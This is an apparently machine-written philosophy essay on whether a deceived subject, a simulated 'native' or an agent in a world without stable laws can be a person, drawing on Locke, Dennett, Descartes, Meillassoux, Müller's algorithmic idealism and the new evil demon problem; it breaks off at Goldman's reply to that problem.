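# Can a deceived agent, or one in a world without stable rules, be a person?

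## What is being asked: persons, deceivers and worlds without stable rules

In philosophy, personhood is the standing that ordinary adult humans have and that stones and thermostats lack. A person can reason, think of herself as herself and answer for what she does, and other people owe her a kind of consideration they don't owe to anything of lower standing. Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives a being that standing. In the sixth century, Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature, and later philosophers have replaced reason with consciousness, responsibility or membership of a community. They have mostly tested their definitions on unusual beings in the ordinary world, such as infants, people with severe brain damage, animals and machines. Another way to test a definition is to imagine an ordinary being in an altered world.

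In 1968 James Cornman and Keith Lehrer imagined a machine, the "braino", whose operator can produce any hallucination in whoever wears its cap. Suppose someone slips the cap onto a schoolteacher while she sleeps and never takes it off. She seems to wake in her own bed and go to work. She promises a pupil that she will reread his essay, forgets, and feels ashamed. The pupil and the essay don't exist, but few people would hesitate to call her a person.

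The case can be changed a little at a time. First, she has worn the cap from birth, so she has no earlier life to remember. Then the operator grows careless, so the classroom has forty desks one day and none the next, and chalk sometimes falls upward. Finally, he feeds her sights and sounds in which nothing she learns ever holds again. At some point in this series we stop being confident that she is a person, and that point depends on what we took a person to be.

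### Three senses of "person"

In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett distinguished two senses of "person" that everyday speech does not separate. A person in his metaphysical sense is, roughly, an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent. A person in the moral sense is an agent who is accountable and has rights and responsibilities. Dennett observed that when a court declares a man insane, people stop holding him accountable and deny him most rights, but still deal with him much as they deal with anyone else. He began by assuming that only a metaphysical person could be a moral person, but by the end he treated the two senses as "two different and unstable resting points on the same continuum".

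Lawyers also use "person" for anything that holds rights and duties under a legal system. A company can be a person in this sense, although, as Young notes in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, nobody thinks a corporation literally has beliefs or wishes. Legislatures can grant this status to anything they choose, so it doesn't settle whether the schoolteacher is a person in the other two senses, that is, whether she is still the right kind of being and whether she still has the highest moral standing.

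Moral patienthood is a lower standing than personhood. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or harm in a way that matters for its own sake, whether or not it is a person. One can wrong a newborn, who is not responsible for anything, and most people think that one can wrong a dog. On the common view, phenomenal consciousness usually makes a being a moral patient. A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Self-consciousness is the further ability to think of oneself as oneself, and as the same subject at different times. A dog in pain is phenomenally conscious but may not be self-conscious in this sense.

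Modern discussion of the thinking being goes back to a chapter that John Locke added to *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I* in 1694. He defined a person as an intelligent thinker, able to reason and reflect, which "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". He also called "person" a forensic term, a word for settling whose acts are whose and what each agent deserves for them. It therefore applies only to intelligent agents "capable of a law, and happiness, and misery".

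Later accounts separate three features of persons that Locke thought belonged to a single life. Considering oneself as oneself is self-consciousness, happiness and misery are usually understood to require phenomenal consciousness, and being capable of a law makes an agent answerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains that persons can think of themselves as lasting through time, and so they plan ahead with an eye to the punishment or reward that may follow. A disordered world undermines this link between self-consciousness and planning, because nobody can plan without some idea of which events follow which.

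The definition does not mention being human. Locke thought that people who heard a parrot "discourse, reason, and philosophize" would still call it a parrot, though a very intelligent one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* interprets him as allowing for non-human persons. He also thought that what a self is made of does not matter, so a being made of software would not fail his test for that reason alone.

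Dennett collected six conditions from the philosophical literature and accepted each of them, on some interpretation, as necessary for being a person in the moral sense:

1. Persons are rational (rationality).
2. Persons are beings to which one ascribes states of mind, such as beliefs, fears and hopes (consciousness, or at least having a mind).
3. Whether something is a person depends partly on the attitude that others take towards it (relations to others).
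4. A person can take such an attitude in return (relations to others).
5. Persons can communicate in words (relations to others).
6. Persons are conscious in some special way, which many philosophers identify with self-consciousness (consciousness).

Dennett read the second condition as requiring less than the experience its wording suggests. He called anything an intentional system if an observer can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. Chess computers qualify, and so, within narrow limits, does a potted ivy that "seeks" the light. On this reading, being rational, having states of mind and being the object of the right attitude are equivalent. A being must meet these three conditions to be able to return the attitude, must be able to return it in order to speak, and must be able to speak in order to become self-conscious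 in the way that accountability requires. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, Dennett argued that people can hold someone responsible for an act only if she was aware of doing it under the description in question, because only then can she give her reasons for it and take in their reasons against it.

Dennett denied that meeting all six conditions is enough to make something a person. He argued that the concept of a person sets an ideal that actual beings only approach, and that any threshold would be arbitrary. If he is right, some of the altered schoolteachers may be persons to a degree, with no fact about whether they count as persons outright.

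Deception alone leaves much of this in place. Dennett noted that when experimenters deceive an animal, it acts on its false beliefs about its surroundings rather than on the surroundings themselves. An observer who knows those beliefs can predict its behaviour as well as before. Similarly, anyone who could watch what the operator shows the schoolteacher in her cap would know that she is about to apologise to a pupil.

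The schoolteacher has trouble meeting the third condition because only the operator is there to take an attitude towards her. Young's reply to Dennett helps by distinguishing being a person in fact from counting as one because others treat you as one. He points out that the Jews whom the Nazi regime regarded as non-persons were still persons. An account that made personhood wholly a matter of treatment would get that case wrong, and would also make the schoolteacher's personhood depend on how the operator treats her.

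Young also describes Jones, whom an accident has left brain-damaged, paralysed, deaf, mute and blind. Jones cannot perceive other agents or communicate with them, so he does not know that any exist. He has only simple desires about the world, such as a wish to live, and no thoughts about his own or anyone else's thoughts. Young argues that people would still treat him as a person, granting him rights and perhaps praising his courage. The point about rights is convincing. The praise is harder to accept, because Jones is too weak to reflect on his wish to live and could hardly have taken any other attitude to his condition. The example strongly supports the claim that a being cut off from everyone is still a moral patient, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it is still an agent who can answer for itself.

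### What a deceiver controls

The classic deceiver comes from Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes imagined a malicious demon of the greatest power and cunning who produces the appearance of sky, earth, colours, shapes and sounds when none of these exist. The victim has no hands, eyes or blood but falsely believes that he has them. Descartes wanted to detach the mind from the senses and find out what it could still be certain of, starting with the cogito, the thinker's certainty that he exists while he thinks. He did not ask whether the victim was still a person, and seems never to have doubted it.

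Much depends on whether the deceiver controls only what an agent perceives or also how she reasons. A deceiver who controls only her perceptions leaves her to draw her own conclusions, so her errors can be good inferences from bad evidence. If the deceiver also interfered with her arithmetic, it would be doing part of her thinking, and it would be unclear whose conclusions they were. Descartes also imagined a god who makes him go wrong whenever he adds two and three, and commentators disagree about whether the demon has that power too.

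In the basic case, a deceiver chooses what an agent perceives in order to mislead it. A deceiver might also tamper with the agent's memory. Locke worried about this because he found nothing in the nature of things to prevent a mind from remembering as its own an act it never did. He relied instead on the goodness of God, who would not transfer from one being to another the consciousness that brings reward or punishment with it, but that assurance is lost if a demon takes God's place.

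That definition does not require disorder. The demon can run a false world as regular as the real one, and regularity helps him, because deception works by exploiting the victim's reasoning. Dennett showed this with a trick from a book on fake antiques. The forger drills a hole right through a conspicuous part of a new table. The buyer reasons that nobody would drill such a hole without a purpose, so the table must have stood in someone's home and must be genuine. The trick needs a victim who is "quite smart, but not quite smart enough" and a world in which holes usually have explanations. If the demon let nothing follow from anything, he could not plant a particular false belief, because no evidence would support one belief over another. At most he could mislead his victim about whether there was an outside world.

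A world can lack stable rules without anyone deceiving its inhabitants. It might be a simulation that runs for centuries on failing hardware that nobody inspects. A simulation need not involve deceit, since its makers might have told the inhabitants everything. Or the disorder might be natural, with nobody causing it and nothing outside that world.

### What "inconsistent" can mean

People call a world inconsistent for largely unrelated reasons. Reports or appearances in it may contradict each other, its rules may change, they may fail at random, or it may have no rules at all.

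Contradictory appearances are the least exotic of these cases. Suppose a program keeps two records of one cup, one placing it in the kitchen and the other in the garden, and uses whichever record it reaches first. An inhabitant sees the cup on the kitchen table, looks out of the window and sees the same cup on the lawn. The computer is still in one definite, consistent state, with two records stored in two places. Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one book and in the leg in another, but no reader concludes that the wound was both in the shoulder and not in the shoulder. A few logicians hold that some contradictions are true, but a program that prints a sentence and then its denial gives them no new example. The inhabitant has conflicting evidence, as people often do, though the conflict is unusually severe.

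Changing rules raise a more fundamental problem. The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux holds that the laws of nature are not necessary, so they could give way at any moment for no reason, or equally well stay as they are. He calls this hyperchaos. *Speculative Solution* (Hecker, Meillassoux and Mackay, 2015) includes a conversation in which he describes a world that is Newtonian for a time and then Einsteinian, and where things sometimes simply disappear. He says its inhabitants could have no physics, only a "chronics", in which they note which physics is in force today, as if it were a fashion.

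Meillassoux thinks people could live in such a world but could not do science there. An experiment takes time, and the breaks would be too large and too disconnected for any theory to hold until it was finished. He compares the inhabitants to drivers, who anticipate what others on the road will do and are mostly right, but sometimes die in crashes.

People can still plan around rules that fail at random, provided that the odds are steady. As Meillassoux points out, randomness has its own laws, which allow people to calculate and anticipate. If the floor gives way at one step in ten thousand, an inhabitant can learn the rate, hold on to the banister and insure against falls. She is in real difficulty only when the rate of failure also keeps changing.

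A world with no rules at all is hard to define. Leibniz held that any sequence follows some law if the law can be complicated enough, and Meillassoux concedes this as a formal point. "No rules" therefore has to mean that no rule the inhabitants could grasp holds long enough for them to learn it, not that no formula fits the world's history. Television static is a poor picture of such a world, because its averages are steady and a patient viewer could discover them. Mackay, the third party to the conversation, links the impulse to picture hyperchaos as white noise to Kant, who held that experience would be impossible if anything could change at any time. Meillassoux rejects Kant's view. He also holds that logic still applies, so even where anything may follow anything, nothing both happens and fails to happen.

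### Five cases

Three of the cases that follow describe an agent and its company, and two describe its surroundings.

A captive is someone who lived an ordinary life before a deceiver took over her senses. The schoolteacher is a captive if the cap went on when she was forty. In that case, she learned her language among real people and has a real sister who may be looking for her.

A native is someone who has existed only inside a simulated world, like the computed people in a story by Stanisław Lem. A schoolteacher who had worn the cap from birth would come close, but she would still have a body and a brain outside the simulation.

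A lone subject is an agent for whom everyone else is a mindless puppet that only seems to be a person. The schoolteacher becomes one if the operator controls every pupil and colleague himself. She then mistakes puppets for people. Young describes the reverse error in a creature called Grundy, who takes human beings for hostile automata and sets out to destroy them. Captives and natives need not be alone in this way, since two captives could meet in the same false world and a million natives could have each other for company.

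A patchy world has rules that mostly hold but sometimes change or fail without a pattern its inhabitants can find. In Meillassoux's world without science, for example, bread nourishes and doors open, but occasionally a street disappears.

In a lawless world, no rule holds long enough for anyone to learn it. Someone who reaches for a cup several times might get the cup the first time, a loud noise the next, and then a sensation of cold, and how often each result occurs never settles either.

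The labels can overlap, so a native may also be a lone subject in a patchy world. Four accounts of personhood bear on all these cases. They base personhood on consciousness, on rationality, on being an agent who can answer for its acts, and on relations to others. The last is a common understanding of personhood in sub-Saharan African thought. Each account faces a different difficulty in each case.

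| Case | Consciousness | Rationality | Responsible agency | Relations to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | Does a false world take anything away from real experience? | Is it reasonable to trust senses that a deceiver controls? | Can she answer for acts that never reach anyone? | Do the ties of her earlier life still count? |
| Native | Does a simulated being have experiences at all? | Can it reason about things that it has never met? | Does it really act, if its acts have effects only in the simulation? | Can natives make persons of one another? |
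| Lone subject | Can it think of itself as itself without other minds? | Can it tell good reasons from bad with nobody to correct it? | To whom does it answer? | Does the deceiver count as company? |
| Patchy world | Does a sense of self survive the breaks? | How many failed expectations can a reasoner absorb? | Who is to blame when an act misfires? | Can people keep promises there? |
| Lawless world | Can there be experience without order? | Is there anything to reason about? | Can anyone act without knowing what will follow? | Could anyone recognise another person twice? |

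## The view that consciousness makes a person

In the Second Meditation, Descartes argued that his demon could not deceive him about his own existence, because a deceiver needs somebody to deceive. He then extended this certainty to sensing. He may be dreaming, in which case he sees no light and hears no noise, but he cannot be wrong that he seems to see and hear. The schoolteacher in the cap is in the same position. No classroom surrounds her, but the operator cannot deceive her about whether she seems to see one, because that appearance is what he is producing.

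Pain supports the same conclusion more directly. The physicist Markus Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, proposes a theory on which the external world is not fundamental, but he adds that someone who hits her head on a brick will probably find this irrelevant. If the operator makes the schoolteacher trip over a desk that isn't there, her shin still hurts even though her belief in the desk is false.

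Anyone who thinks that consciousness makes a person can turn these observations into an argument:

1. Whenever a deceiver deceives a subject, things seem some way to her, whatever the truth about the world.
2. What a subject experiences depends only on her inner states, so a false world can give her the same experiences as a real one.
3. A simulated subject can have experiences at all.
4. Having experiences is enough to make a subject a person.
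5. So a deceived subject, whether captive or native, can be a person.

The cogito assures each thinker that she exists, but it doesn't show anyone else whether there is a thinker under the cap. If a demon built a doll that repeated "I think, therefore I am," there would be no thinker in the doll to deceive. To conclude from outside that the schoolteacher still has experiences, we need a view about what experience depends on, which is why the argument needs the claim about inner states. That claim is enough for a captive, who has a living brain. For a native, the argument also needs the claim that simulated subjects can have experiences.

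The cogito also covers only the time when Descartes is thinking. In a passage from the Third Meditation that *Mental Conflict* (1979) discusses, he declares that no deceiver can make him "nothing at the time of thinking that I am something". That doesn't show that he existed yesterday as the person he remembers being. The eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg thought that it didn't even establish an "I", only that thinking was going on.

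### Experience without contact with the world

A subject's inner states are whatever is going on in her brain or program, excluding her surroundings and her past. These states seem to determine what she experiences. People have vivid dreams with their eyes shut, and electrical stimulation of the visual cortex makes them see flashes of light that aren't there. If the operator puts the schoolteacher's brain into exactly the state that a real classroom would have produced, it is hard to see what her experience could be missing.

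Naive realists think the captive's experience is missing something, because they hold that when someone sees a desk, the desk itself is part of her experience, much as the other person is part of a handshake. On this view, the captive's last sight of a real desk and her first sight of a false one are different kinds of event, even if she notices no change. M. G. F. Martin, a leading naive realist, says only that the subject of a perfect hallucination cannot tell it from seeing by reflecting on it. William Fish goes further and holds that hallucinations have no felt character, so the captive would have no visual experience but would still be convinced that she could see.

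Critics of naive realism reply that if a pattern of brain activity is enough to produce the hallucination, and the same pattern occurs when she sees a real desk, then whatever it produces must be present in both cases, and the desk seems to add nothing. Martin answers that the brain by itself produces only something the subject cannot tell from seeing. If so, the real desk can still make a difference. The dispute is unresolved, but the captive would still be conscious if naive realism were true. It is a theory of perception, and even Fish's version leaves her with her thoughts and, unless someone extends the theory to bodily feeling, with her pains. The native's case is weaker, since it may never have perceived anything, unless the data structures behind its world count as things to perceive.

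Fred Dretske, a representationalist, held that an experience is a state that represents the world as being some way, and that the properties it represents determine what the experience is like. A state of the visual system can represent red because natural selection gave that system the function of indicating colours. Two beings with identical inner states but different histories could therefore have different experiences, and Dretske accepted that a perfect duplicate of a person, formed by chance, would have no experiences at all.

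On this theory the captive has experiences. Her eyes and visual cortex evolved in the usual way, and a state whose function is to indicate red still represents red when the operator triggers it falsely. This is true even if she has worn the cap since birth. Whether natives have experiences depends on their origins. If their simulated world began with simple creatures and selection continued there for a very long time, their senses may have acquired functions in much the way ours did. A native whom a programmer assembled this morning has no such ancestry and so, it seems, no experiences, even if its inner states match those of an evolved neighbour. Natives also could not acquire experiences by evolving in a lawless world. Selection favours a sense organ because what it indicates keeps mattering in the same way, and nothing in a lawless world matters in the same way for long.

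If two natives scream in the same way, for the same internal reasons, it is hard to accept that only one is in pain because only one had ancestors. This favors the claim about inner states but doesn't prove it. Captives are still persons whether or not that claim is true, but whether natives are persons depends on it.

### Can a simulated subject have experiences?

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that damage causes and that causes wincing, complaint and avoidance. Anything with the right organisation can have such a state. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reports a related argument by Tyler Bancroft. He argues that brain cells obey the laws of physics, mathematics can describe them as precisely as we like, and computers can solve the equations, so we have to take seriously the possibility that a simulated brain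 is conscious. This argument shows that a computer could reproduce what a brain does. But a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates, as a simulated storm contains no water, so the argument needs functionalism, or something like it, to conclude that the computer could also have experiences.

Philosophers on the other side tie consciousness to biology. Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that it may arise from the way neurons convert information from electrical to chemical form and back. If so, a simulation that copied the network of neurons but not their chemistry would not be conscious.

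Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, calls the biological position a minority view. He says it conflicts with functionalism and with two prominent scientific theories, global workspace theory and integrated information theory. According to the first, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, and according to the second, consciousness depends on how far the parts of a physical system act as a single whole. He is right that neither theory restricts consciousness to living tissue. But integrated information theory gives little support to the idea that natives are conscious. Giulio Tononi, who devised it, holds that consciousness depends on a machine's physical wiring, and that an ordinary digital computer would have almost none whatever program it ran.

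Müller thinks that consciousness, where it occurs, is a property of an abstract pattern of information. Brains and computers can both represent such a pattern, but neither creates it. Simulating a conscious mind is therefore possible if and only if giving birth to one is, and he thinks both are possible.

No experiment seems likely to settle whether a simulated mind is conscious. Müller points out that neither observing such a mind nor asking it whether it has an inner life would tell us. A conscious native that goes through the cogito would be right, but a native that isn't conscious would print the same words.

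### Müller's theory of what an observer sees next

Müller's theory starts with the observer, whereas physicists usually start with a world and work out what an observer in it will see. His theory matters here because it gives a mathematical account of what happens to a native, from the native's point of view, when someone outside interferes with its world.

In this theory, an observer at any moment is a string of 0s and 1s that encodes everything she perceives and remembers, consciously or not. Müller does not assume an external world that contains the string. In the version he has worked out in detail, the string grows one bit at a time, and a single law determines the probabilities for the next bit.

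The law uses algorithmic probability. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and give it a program made by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The algorithmic probability of a string is the chance that the computer's output begins with that string. A particular program of 10 bits comes up about once in a thousand attempts, and one of 20 bits about once in a million. Strings that a short program can produce are therefore much more probable than strings that need a long one. If P(x) is the probability of the string x, and xb is that string with the bit b added, then the chance that b comes next is

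P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x),

apart from a correction for runs in which the computer stops printing. Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, gives a simple case. After n ones in a row, the chance of a zero falls roughly as 1/n. In general, the observer's likely future is the one that an ideal forecaster would predict from a complete description of her present state. The probability isn't her own opinion. An insect walking off the edge of a table has a high chance of falling whether or not it can form opinions.

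From this Müller proves that observers have some chance of finding themselves in what looks like an external world. Let μ be the probabilities of the observer's possible futures in some computable world, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates those probabilities. With a probability of at least 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, the observer's real chances approach μ as her string grows. She can then make correct predictions by treating herself as living in that world. Simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones. A lawless world, whose history no short program could reproduce, would presumably be extremely improbable but not impossible.

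Suppose that Alice's world contains a pattern she calls Bob. Her world fixes the chances of what she will see Bob do next, while the law fixes the chances of what Bob himself will experience next. In ordinary physics these chances could not differ. In this theory their agreement has to be proved, and Müller proves it for the long run, as Bob's string grows, provided Bob forgets nothing. The chances can differ if Bob's state is much simpler than the laws of Alice's world together with the instructions for locating him in it, because his state then contains too little evidence of that world. Alice may then see Bob watch the sun rise when Bob himself will almost certainly experience something else. Müller calls Bob in this case a "probabilistic zombie" for Alice.

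Müller applied this to simulations. A closed simulation takes in no information from outside once it is running, except perhaps random bits. While a being in it is still simple, it is a probabilistic zombie. As it grows more complex, what the programmers see on the screen increasingly matches what it is likely to experience. But its chances of having those experiences would be the same if nobody had run the program, because they follow from mathematical facts about the simulated world. Müller concluded that running a closed simulation in which someone suffers is ethically unproblematic, much as watching a war documentary doesn't harm the soldiers in it. An open simulation takes in information from outside, for instance because its programmers talk to the inhabitants. In the long run, the shortest program that reproduces an inhabitant's states has to include part of the programmers' world.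 Their choices therefore affect what the inhabitant experiences, and they harm it if they torture it.

Strangely, the theory implies that a demon who wrote an entire false world in advance and then left it alone would be running a closed simulation, and would have done nothing to the natives in it. If he instead kept choosing what they saw, he would have power over them, but only once his interference had left enough of a pattern in their states.

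Müller later described what happens before that point. Your computer simulates a simple world in which intelligence has evolved, and one of its inhabitants is Charlie. Her state is complex enough for her likely experiences to match what you see on the screen. You then place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house, and the Charlie on the screen will almost certainly be astonished. But the probabilities of what Charlie herself experiences next depend only on her state, which you haven't changed, and everything in that state points to a world without such rabbits. So she will probably go on experiencing her ordinary street, and the figure on your screen now represents a very improbable continuation of her.

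By then Müller had replaced "zombie" with "changeling", because the older word suggested that the being wasn't conscious. He wrote that if Charlie was conscious, there is no reason to doubt that the changeling is too. She remembers Charlie's life as her own and feels like Charlie's rightful successor. On this account, a world that someone patches from outside would be full of conscious beings. But there would be no guarantee that the being who sees a street disappear is the one who was likely to follow from the being who walked down it a moment before.

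Müller does not equate having a first-person perspective in his sense with being conscious. He compares his approach to measuring the information in a digitised painting without deciding whether the painting is beautiful. McQueen and Müller (2026) say more explicitly in *Realism about the external world* that a patient under anaesthetic is still in one of these first-person states, and that some of the states belong to nothing mental at all. So the theory can predict what would probably come next for a native without determining whether the native feels anything.

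### Objections to the theory

That paper is an adversarial collaboration, in which two people who disagree write up their dispute together. Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external world, raised two objections.

One problem is that Müller doesn't say what his theory's probabilities are about. Perhaps there are selves that move from one state to another. Then some states might have nobody in them, and if your sister made an improbable move, you might be left talking to one of those. The number of selves would also be definite, but Müller's treatment of other puzzles depends on there being no definite number. Or perhaps selves are just series of states that belong together, as Derek Parfit thought. But Parfit could appeal to continuity in space and time, and Müller's states have no location. Similarity can't pick out the series either, because states in which you read the next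 sentence, reread this one, or throw the page away all continue your present state. If only the most probable series counted as a self, no self could ever have an improbable experience.

Müller replied that the theory needs no selves. People can use it to work out what to expect, just as physicists use quantum theory while they still dispute what its probabilities mean. If someone copied Alice repeatedly, all the copies who claimed to be conscious would be equally right. McQueen and Müller agreed that the interpretation of the probabilities needs more work, especially because nobody can check them by repeating an experiment and counting the results. This gap may be tolerable in a theory of physics, but it is serious in an account of persons, because a person is supposed to be a subject who continues over time. Müller counts it as a merit of his theory that it contains no such subject at the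 basic level.

McQueen's other objection concerns Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from disordered matter, with false memories, and usually fall apart at once. They are the closest natural case of a deceived being with no stable world around it. Some cosmological models predict far more of them than of ordinary observers. Müller argued that you should still expect ordinary life to continue, because that is the simpler continuation of your present state. McQueen answered that a state includes unconscious information, which might already register the surrounding chaos, as the insect's nervous system may register the edge of the table, and that the collapse would then be the predictable continuation. Müller replied that in almost all such brains neither the conscious nor the unconscious part would carry any information about the surroundings, since chance put them together. He accepted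 that the theory needs a fuller account of how observers should predict their future when they know only part of their own state. He also accepted that some states can be "deceiving", meaning that the conscious part would lead a rational agent to conclusions very different from those that the whole state supports. A brain in a vat is his example, and the captive is another.

*Algorithmic Idealism I* (Sienicki 2024, revised August 2026) separates the theorems from what people have inferred from them. Müller's convergence results hold for the version in which strings only grow. His claims about simulations are predictions of a particular theory, which physics does not otherwise support, and a law about which state comes next does not assign moral status to anyone. Sienicki warns against concluding that shutting down a simulation is automatically harmless. The warning applies with more force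 to Müller's claim about suffering in closed simulations, because if the theory is wrong and the natives are conscious, whoever runs the program is torturing them.

### Whether consciousness is enough

Müller's 2017 paper uses a bat flying through a cave as its example of an observer. The bat may next see more cave, find that the passage has collapsed or, very improbably, see a huge rock of gold appear out of nowhere. If bats are conscious, this one would have experiences whether its world was orderly, false or patchy. Yet hardly anyone thinks the bat is a person, and the reason it isn't one has nothing to do with whether its world is orderly or real.

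So the fourth premise is too weak a test as it stands. Its defenders could call every conscious being a person, but then "person" would mean only "subject of experience", and we would need another word for the standing that adult humans have and bats lack. Experience alone does support the claim that a being is a moral patient, and deception makes a moral patient's position worse. Chomanski borrows Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, on which one being is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. A deceiver's victim is in this position with respect to nearly everything, whether the victim is a simulated mouse or a simulated schoolteacher.

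A few philosophers doubt that experience is necessary, and would call an agent a person even if it felt nothing, provided it answered for its acts. Those who consider consciousness central usually also require self-consciousness over time, as Locke did. The cogito cannot establish this because it covers only the present. A deceiver who cannot make the schoolteacher's present experience unreal may still be able to falsify her memories.

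### A deceiver who edits memories

On Locke's account, someone is the same person who did a past act if and only if her consciousness reaches back to that act. Natives are especially vulnerable to interference with this consciousness. Chomanski quotes Anders Sandberg's observation that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change a simulated being's mental states. He also quotes a passage in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a manager who directly adjusts such a being's psychology and returns its world to an earlier save point. Müller's theory helps little with such cases because observers never forget in the version he has worked out.

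Suppose the operator deletes the schoolteacher's memory of promising to reread the essay. Locke held that a man who permanently loses all memory of part of his life is still the same man who did the forgotten acts, but not the same person. On this view, the schoolteacher would be the same human being who made the promise, but a different person.

Locke's rule seems too strict, and in the eighteenth century Thomas Reid showed that it leads to a contradiction. In his example, a young officer captures an enemy standard and remembers being flogged as a boy. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. Later followers of Locke avoid this contradiction by letting chains of overlapping memories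 connect a person to her past. The schoolteacher remembers this morning, and this morning she still remembered her promise, so she is the person who made it. A deceiver could cut her off from her past only by breaking every such chain.

Adding a memory causes a different problem. If the operator gives her a vivid memory of slapping a pupil, Locke's rule seems to make her the person who did it, although nobody did. The usual fix is to count a memory only if the remembered experience caused it in roughly the normal way, so the false memory would not make her the person who slapped the pupil. But then who she is depends on causes she cannot inspect. Müller imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate her. If someone asks the simulated patient whether she has just woken from her deathbed, she will say yes, even if the original died and a copy with implanted memories took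 her place.

Neither kind of edit stops the schoolteacher from being a person, though both affect which earlier person she is. A native assembled this morning with forty years of invented memories is wrong about almost her whole past. But she can form an intention at nine o'clock and recognise it as her own at ten, and from then on she fits Locke's definition of a person as well as anyone does.

The operator could also reset the schoolteacher every midnight to the state she was in on one Monday morning. Each day she teaches, makes promises for Tuesday and goes to bed, and she never remembers any of the other repeated days. Locke thought that if one body had two separate consciousnesses, one by day and one by night, there would be two persons in it. But the schoolteacher wakes each day with the same memories of her life before that Monday, so each day's memories connect her to the same earlier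 woman. It is unclear whether one person is living the same day repeatedly or a new person begins each morning, but on each day there is somebody who can plan a lesson and remember having planned it.

If the operator shortens the interval between resets enough, the agent loses this ability. With a reset every minute, she can finish a thought but not carry out a plan. With several resets a second, no thought lasts long enough to refer back to another. She may still have experiences, and her shin may hurt as much as before, so the operator still wrongs her. But she can no longer think of herself as the same subject at different times, so by Locke's definition she is no longer a person. A lawless world that left her memory intact need not have this effect, because she could still remember her earlier experiences, even if they made no sense. Kant would have disagreed, since he held that nobody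 could remain aware of herself as one subject if her experience had no order.

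## The view that rationality makes a person

Philosophers who follow Boethius think a person is a being that can form beliefs for reasons, check them against its other beliefs, and revise them when they fail the check. When a schoolteacher hears the bell, for example, she concludes that the lesson is over. If the clock shows only half past ten, she doubts the bell, and if her watch shows the same time, she changes her mind and goes on teaching. On this view, she is a person because she can reason this way. A bat may also form beliefs about what is in front of it, but as far as anyone can tell it never asks whether an echo has misled it.

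But there is no bell, clock or watch, and while she wears the cap, nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. Donald Davidson argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, but most writers on deceived reasoners assume that such a case is possible. If being rational means mostly getting things right, the operator made her irrational when he put the cap on her as she slept, and on this view she then stopped being a person. If it means responding well to how things seem, he may not have affected her rationality at all.

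### Two subjects alike from the inside

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have argued about such victims for more than forty years, though rarely with personhood in mind. Keith Lehrer, one of the inventors of the braino, published the central case with Stewart Cohen in 1983. Descartes had used his demon to ask how anyone can know that she isn't its victim. Lehrer and Cohen asked how we should judge the beliefs of someone who is. Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem.

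Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, illustrates the problem with two women. Norma walks in a park, and her eyes work normally. Vicki floats in a vat of nutrients while a computer gives her exactly the experiences Norma has. Both believe there is a tree ahead, but only Norma knows it. Still, Vicki seems to have just as good a basis for her belief, and most philosophers who discuss the case find it natural to call the two beliefs equally justified.

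In *Reliabilism and Demon World Victims*, Wilson Mulnix (2013) finds two intuitions behind this reaction. The first is that we must judge Vicki's belief the same way we judge Norma's. The second is that Vicki's belief is justified because she formed it responsibly. Richard Fumerton accepts the first intuition but points out that it leaves open whether either belief is justified.

The case threatens reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory of justification. Goldman wanted to explain justification without notions such as reasonableness, so he looked at how beliefs arise. Guesswork and wishful thinking often produce false beliefs, while seeing and remembering mostly produce true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008),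 he left the required proportion of true beliefs vague, but it must be well above half.

Suppose that Norma and Vicki each form 1,000 beliefs through the same visual process. In Norma's world the process is right 95% of the time, so 950 of her beliefs are true. In Vicki's world it is never right. Reliabilism implies that all of Norma's beliefs are justified, including the 50 false ones, and that none of Vicki's are. So when Norma and Vicki reach the same false belief from the same experience and by the same reasoning, only Norma's is justified on this view.

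The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument against reliabilism in three steps:

1. A deceived subject's beliefs are as well justified as our own.
2. Her beliefs come from processes that are not reliable at all.
3. So, assuming that our own beliefs are justified, a belief can be justified even if it comes from an unreliable process.

For a captive, the result also depends on how we measure reliability. Suppose the schoolteacher forms equally many beliefs by sight each year, and that 95% of them were true in the forty years before the cap went on and none have been true since. Averaged over her life, her eyesight would still be 76% reliable after ten years under the cap, and would not fall to 50% until she was 76 years old. Goldman instead measured how reliable the process is in the kind of environment where she forms the belief. On his measure,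 her new beliefs about what she sees stop being justified on her first morning under the cap, though she notices no change.

Cohen also imagined two people in the same demon world, one who reasons by standard logic and one who is thoroughly confused. The demon makes both people's ways of forming beliefs unreliable. As Wilson Mulnix notes, under reliabilism both people's beliefs are then unjustified, while Cohen thought the careful reasoner's beliefs were justified. This pair is more relevant to personhood than Norma and Vicki are, because these two differ only in how they think.

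### Goldman's replies

In 1986 Goldman proposed judging a belief-forming process by how it performs in normal worlds, meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. We believe that eyesight is a good guide to what is nearby, so it is reliable in normal worlds. Vicki's beliefs can therefore be justified even though her own world is far from normal.

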